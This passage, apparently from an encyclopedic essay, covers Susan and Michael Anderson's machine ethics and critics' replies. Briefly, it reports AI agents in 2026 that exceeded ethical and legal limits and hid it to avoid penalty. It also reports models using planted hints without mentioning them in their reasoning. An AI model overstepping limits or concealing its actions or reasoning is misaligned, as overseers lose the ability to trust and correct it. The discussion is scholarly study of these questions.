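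She answered the complaint about narrow domains by predicting that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous systems would work in particular domains with a limited number of relevant features. This was reasonable for pill-reminding robots but proved wrong about AI in general. Within two years, millions of people were using the same chatbot for unrelated subjects, including taxes and marriage.

The method also requires ethicists to agree. Anderson and colleagues argued in 2018 that this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another. The Andersons generally held that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that choosing to keep a machine out of a decision also has moral consequences, since people lose whatever good it would have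 done. This objection is strongest when the decision would otherwise be made by a tired human or by no one at all.

### How language models learn instead

Today's language models learn ethical behaviour differently. Developers first train a neural network to predict huge amounts of text, including moral judgements in sources as varied as court rulings and advice columns. They then adjust it using example answers and ratings of its own answers, which come from people or from other models following written guidelines. Nobody scores the duties in each case, and the process doesn't produce a separate decision principle that people can read.

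The constitution that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models is not much like the Andersons' principles either. It mostly explains considerations and leaves Claude to weigh them using good judgement, though it includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. The reliance on judgement makes it closer to Ross than to MedEthEx. Anderson would presumably have disliked the absolute prohibitions, because she held that any duty can be outweighed.

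In a 2021 interview, Michael Anderson doubted that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had much to offer machine ethics. He said that it needs a lot of data and that ethics has little. He added that such systems are black boxes trained on unvetted data, that he could not see how anyone would guarantee that they would behave ethically, and that people were unlikely to accept them without a guarantee.

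Michael was wrong about the data. Labelled dilemmas were scarce, but ordinary writing about right and wrong was plentiful, and it was enough for models to discuss a case like the refused antibiotic in plain English without any scores. Lennon (2024), in *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Reasoning*, reported a study in which 299 adults rated AI-written answers to moral questions above those of undergraduates. Like the Ethical Turing Test, this measures what people think of the answers, though undergraduates are a less demanding comparison than ethicists. Michael was also wrong about acceptance, since enormous numbers of people adopted these systems without any guarantee.

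His point about guarantees has held up much better. Churchill describes AI agents in 2026 that exceeded ethical and legal limits and then hid what they had done to avoid a penalty. If he is right that they recognised the limits, giving a model knowledge of ethics does not ensure that it acts on it.

The Andersons' approach also remains better for explaining choices. GenEth can trace a choice to a condition in its principle, and from there to the cases that led to that condition. A language model can write a fluent justification, but it may not reflect how the model produced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

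A language model could interpret the situation and supply the scores, while an explicit principle determines the choice. People would no longer have to set the numbers by hand, but the choice would be only as reliable as the model's scoring. The principle itself would still be open to inspection. Anyone who reads GenEth's driving principle can find the problem with the swerving car before the principle is used in a real one.

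## What does she think about ethical machines, and how has she answered critics?

Anderson did not want people to build all their values into machines, because people often behave badly. She made this case in December 2016 in an opinion piece, *The Promise of Ethical Machines*, which the World Economic Forum republished as *If Hollywood has taught us anything, it's that robots need ethics*. She argued that evolution has given people a tendency to favour themselves and their own group, which nobody designing an ethical machine would want to include. A machine without this tendency would probably behave better than most people and could be a role model for them. In the 2021 conversation she complained that AI researchers were trying to reproduce human thinking and even human values, although people are "not ideal beings".

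She seems to have objected more to how people behave than to what they value. Her own systems learned from ethicists' judgements, which are also human values.

She also thought that people judge more objectively when the question is how a machine should act. The Andersons developed this point in jointly signed replies in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They compared it to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what position they will have in society. Someone deciding how a care robot should treat patients can imagine being the patient, and has no bad habits of their own to defend. This is plausible for people who expect to be subject to the machine's decisions, but less so for a company buying a robot to collect debts, since the company may well want the robot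 to favour it.

The hope that machines will be role models is more speculative. Anderson offered no evidence that people would imitate them, and a robot that always stays calm may not impress a tired nurse, because the robot doesn't feel anger.

In 2021 Anderson said that AI is neutral in itself, and that whether to fear it depends on how people develop it and who uses it. She said AI systems could become "super weapons" if developers gave them human faults such as self-centredness and let anyone use them. Her account omits the possibility that well-meaning developers give a machine a badly specified goal and it does damage without being selfish. Anderson could count that as a fault in development, but then her claim that AI is neutral has little content. Michael Anderson, answering the same question, saw no option except to trust science, and hoped that AI might preserve intelligence if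 humanity died out.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Anderson thought Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics were a poor basis for machine ethics, though people who hear about the field often say that Asimov solved the problem long ago with them. She also thought that Asimov himself had rejected the laws in "The Bicentennial Man". Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

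Andrew, the robot in the story, starts as a household servant and discovers a talent for woodcarving. He wins his freedom in court, but he still has to follow the laws. When some bullies order him to take himself apart, he must obey, and he can't fight back without risking injury to them. A member of the family he used to serve rescues him just in time.

In her 2005 paper, Anderson argued that the laws are wrong whether or not Andrew has moral standing. If he does, they make him a slave, and she read the story as partly about slavery in the United States. Even if he doesn't, they let people practise cruelty on something very like a person.

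Her main objection to Asimov's laws in 2021 was that they form a hierarchy with an absolute duty at the top. Like Ross, she held that any duty can give way to a stronger one. The Andersons' 2019 replies give the example of a robot that pushes a small child over to stop him running in front of a car. The First Law forbids both pushing the child, because it hurts him, and standing by. A robot using prima facie duties can weigh the harm of a bruise against the harm of being hit by a car.

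This objection is convincing as ethics, but an absolute rule may still be a sensible precaution in a machine. A robot will sometimes misjudge harm, and a user may be able to talk it into misjudging. An absolute rule gives some protection against both.

Michael Anderson criticised Asimov's laws on similar grounds but was kinder, calling them a landmark and pointing out that Asimov had invented them to generate stories.

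### Should people be kind to robots?

In the 2005 paper, Anderson reviewed the qualities philosophers had proposed as necessary for moral standing or rights, including the ability to suffer, self-consciousness, the ability to desire the thing one has a right to, and the ability to act morally. She thought Andrew had most or all of these. She was doubtful about another candidate, emotionality, because emotions often stop people from acting well.

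By 2021 she had settled on sentience, because she thought only a sentient being would care what happens to it. But nobody can directly observe whether anyone else is sentient, and a sceptic can always say that a robot's programmers made it talk about its feelings.

Anderson got around this problem with an argument from Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that animals have no rights, but that people should treat them well because someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people. He therefore thought that a dog that has served its master faithfully should have a home until it dies. Anderson extended the argument to machines, saying that people should treat anything that resembles human beings in form or function as if it had moral standing. She had noted a limit to Kant's argument in 2005. It lets people use machines for their own purposes as long as they don't mistreat them, so it does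 not give machines the same status as human beings.

The argument depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to things that resemble people makes someone crueller to people. Anderson illustrated this with Andrew's bullies, who go on to insult his rescuer, but they are fictional and were bullies to begin with. Video games are a harder test, because players kill enormous numbers of human-looking figures and researchers still dispute whether this makes them even slightly more aggressive. A robot in the same room may affect people differently, but that needs evidence.

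Resemblance is also a poor guide to which machines need protection. Anderson's rule would give some protection to a lifelike doll but none to a sentient machine that looked like a filing cabinet and did nothing recognisably human. The rule works better as a precaution for humanoid robots, and Formosa and Ryan defend roughly that version in *Making Moral Machines*. They think it might be wrong to use advanced humanoid robots as slaves, because doing so could encourage people to treat one another badly, but they see no such problem with a simple driverless car.

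Anderson's argument would support an AI company's ban on users being cruel to its chatbots, even if chatbots feel nothing, provided that cruelty to a chatbot makes people crueller to one another.

She changed her mind about whether a machine acting on ethical principles needs to know if its own interests count. In 2005 she thought it did, but in 2021 she said this was not important for deciding how it should treat others. The later view is right about most of what a care robot does, since the robot can work out what a patient needs without knowing whether its own interests count. But the question matters again if the robot has to choose between serious damage to itself and a small inconvenience to the patient.

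### Driverless cars and public opinion

The Andersons long held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions on their own, because even ethicists disagree about such decisions. Anderson also thought that machines should generally learn from the judgements of applied ethicists, because they have expertise that other people lack. By 2021 she had made an exception to both views for driverless cars, after discussions with Edmond Awad. He had led the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in a crash.

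Her argument started from the claim that everyone agrees it is important to cause the least harm. Human drivers are often tired, distracted or impaired, so replacing them all with driverless cars would save lives. But the public was resisting the cars, partly because one had killed someone in Arizona. If people could say what the cars should do when a death is unavoidable, and the cars followed the majority view in each society, the public might accept them.

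The Andersons, Awad and the logician Beishui Liao had proposed a way of doing this in *An Approach for Combining Ethical Principles with Public Opinion to Guide Public Policy* (2020). Researchers write short scenarios in which values conflict and ask members of the public which option they prefer. A machine-learning program then looks for principles that fit the answers. These principles state the policy that the public's choices imply, and can also guide an autonomous system. Suppose most people would have a car swerve and kill its one passenger to save five pedestrians, but not to save one. The program might infer that the car should swerve only if this saves more people than it kills. This method is close to the Andersons' earlier one, except that the answers come from the public instead of ethicists.

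A majority's answers may not fit any consistent principle, though, even if each person's answers are consistent. They can also be unfair. Respondents to the Moral Machine showed some preference for sparing people of higher social status, the sort of human value Anderson wanted to keep out of machines. She expected ethicists and others to challenge the majority's rules over time, as people do with laws. She favored consulting the majority because this would get safer cars on the road, and she never said that the majority would be right about whom to save.

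Anderson said that her new position was consistent with the old one, because humans would still make the life-and-death decisions by giving the cars their rules. This seems wrong. Every machine the Andersons built followed a principle that came from human judgements, so by this reasoning none of their machines could have broken the old restriction. A simpler account is that she dropped the restriction for cars because they were expected to save so many lives.

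### The case against artificial moral agents

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2018) made the most thorough attack on the field's aims in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. They used "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that can reason morally about a situation without human input at the time. They found all the reasons researchers gave for building one inadequate, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly had ethical reasoning skills. The Andersons replied the following year in the article by Poulsen and colleagues, which contained separate replies from several researchers and commentators.

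One common reason given for building ethical machines was that they are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example was Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to the operator. The Andersons said they had instead meant that the need for machine ethics is inevitable, because people are already developing autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They added that they too wanted humans to keep some decisions, such as those on which ethicists disagree. Their reply works for machines that have to act before a human could step in, like a car that must brake in an emergency. For slower decisions, people can often leave the choice to a human, as with Corti.

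Another reason was to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins pointed out that lawn mowers are dangerous too, but manufacturers fit them with guards instead of teaching them ethics. If the aim is safety, they said, researchers should talk about safe robots. The Andersons answered that ethics means finding the best action, which goes beyond avoiding harm. Formosa and Ryan strengthen this reply with the case of a patient who refuses medication. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure the patient always takes it, ignoring the patient's right to refuse.

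This reply shows that safety isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the robot must reason about ethics itself, because a designer could build in rules about when to accept a refusal. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the 2019 article, argued that such rules are enough for healthcare robots with a limited job. To show that they aren't, the Andersons also need their claim that designers can't foresee every situation.

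Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worried that calling a robot "moral" would encourage users to believe that it cares about them, and noted that some philosophers consider emotions necessary for moral judgement. The Andersons agreed that deceiving vulnerable people about a robot's feelings is wrong. They wanted robots to recognise human feelings without having any, because people get carried away by theirs. Anderson had conceded in 2005 that humans need empathy to act morally, but saw no reason why a machine without empathy could not take suffering into account. Current language models offer some support for her view, since they can explain why a humiliated patient might refuse help, whether or not they feel anything.

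#### Complexity and trust

Some researchers had argued that complex robots need ethics because nobody can predict what they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggested restricting where people use such robots. For example, nobody can predict what move AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, will make next, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. The Andersons replied that a learned principle governs everything their machines do, and "ideally" ensures ethical behaviour even in situations nobody anticipated. They said they had observed this in their own projects, and that people's record is worse.

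This is their weakest reply. Those projects covered a few narrow domains, and even there GenEth's principle for driving produces contradictory results in the case of the driver who swerves to miss a child.

The Andersons had a better answer to the objection about trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whether the public was supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process, and objected that algorithms are often black boxes. The Andersons could say that theirs were not, since their principles are open to inspection. This might not make people trust the robot, though. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also contributed to the 2019 article, said that nobody would know without field trials.

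#### The fourth glass of wine

Some researchers also hoped that ethical machines would refuse to take part in immoral acts. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered with two cases in which it is unclear what a good machine would do. In one, an elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. In the other, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start.

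The Andersons treated the wine as an ordinary conflict between respecting autonomy and preventing harm. If the man's doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking, because the man is depressed or because alcohol is dangerous with his medication, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. This is a reasonable answer, but much of it depends on the doctor's instructions. Erica Neely, another contributor, thought that the robot's purpose and what the man had agreed to also mattered, and that a dying patient should perhaps get his wine. The Andersons did not work through the car case, which is harder because there is no doctor to consult and no time.

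#### Could machines reason better than people?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that a machine can be a better moral reasoner only if there is a standard of moral truth to judge it by, and philosophers dispute whether anyone knows one. The Andersons used agreement among ethicists as their standard. They thought it unfair to reject the whole field because of extreme dilemmas, since most of an eldercare robot's choices are about things like offering to do a task or recharging its battery. Agreement among ethicists is a good enough standard for such choices, even if it doesn't prove what is morally true.

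Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also warned of moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral decisions to machines get worse at making them. The Andersons again replied that machines could be role models and speed up people's moral learning. But a role model helps only someone who still has decisions to make. If a robot handles every argument a son has with his mother about her pills, he gets no practice at respecting her wishes.

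The last reason is that building ethical machines helps people understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins objected that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason. But the Andersons were trying to improve the theories by finding unstated principles and exposing inconsistencies, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do not seem to have replied directly to the Andersons, but others have continued the argument on both sides. In 2019, Winfield thought van Wynsberghe and Robbins's proposed moratorium was premature because the few explicit ethical agents that existed were laboratory prototypes.

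### Is machine ethics the wrong approach to safety?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made a more radical objection in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), in whose subtitle he called machine ethics "a wrong approach". He argued that people don't agree on ethics, and that a machine with human moral standards would sometimes act immorally, as humans do, which he considered unacceptable in a very powerful machine. He wanted researchers to develop systems that could be proved safe even after improving themselves, and to confine dangerous AI in the meantime.

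Two of these points do little damage to Anderson's position, because she also thought human conduct was too low a standard and wanted autonomous machines only where ethicists agree. The demand for proof is more serious. An ethical principle restrains a machine only as long as the machine uses it, and the Andersons had no method for ensuring that a system able to rewrite itself would keep the principle. Even a simple robot is vulnerable. Winfield described an experiment in which changing less than one line of code made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive.

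But safety engineering can't entirely replace machine ethics. To prove that a care robot is safe, someone has to define "safe", including whether it is safe to leave a patient alone after she refuses her pills. The Andersons were working on this sort of question. Michael said in 2021 that machines more intelligent than people might never exist, but that people who gave no thought to how such machines should behave would have little say in it.

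### Recent work on moral agents and advisers

Later critics have been more concerned with how ethical machines would affect people. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* (2021) accepts research on such machines but opposes using early versions in practice. One risk it describes is that people under pressure to be efficient would accept a "moral calculator's" answers without question and gradually consider a narrower range of moral arguments. This is a more specific version of the deskilling objection, and it applies even to a machine that only gives advice.

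Others doubt that a machine can be moral at all. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* uses virtue ethics, which judges people by their character, to argue that AI systems cannot act for the right reasons, however well they imitate a good person. Anderson could have accepted much of this. She wanted machines that do the right thing and can justify it with a principle, but she never claimed they would be virtuous.

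Some researchers have returned to machines that advise people, which Anderson recommended as a first step in 2005. She argued that an adviser avoids the question of the machine's status and that the public would probably accept it more easily. It can also stick to a few kinds of problem, ask the user for missing information and hand over dilemmas that ethicists have not settled.

*Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* applies this idea to several language models working together. It draws on an earlier proposal for an adviser that is impartial and consistent but adjusts to each user's values. Anderson would probably have objected to the adjustment. If a user's values favour his own family or nation, an adviser that adopts those values will help him favour them more consistently.
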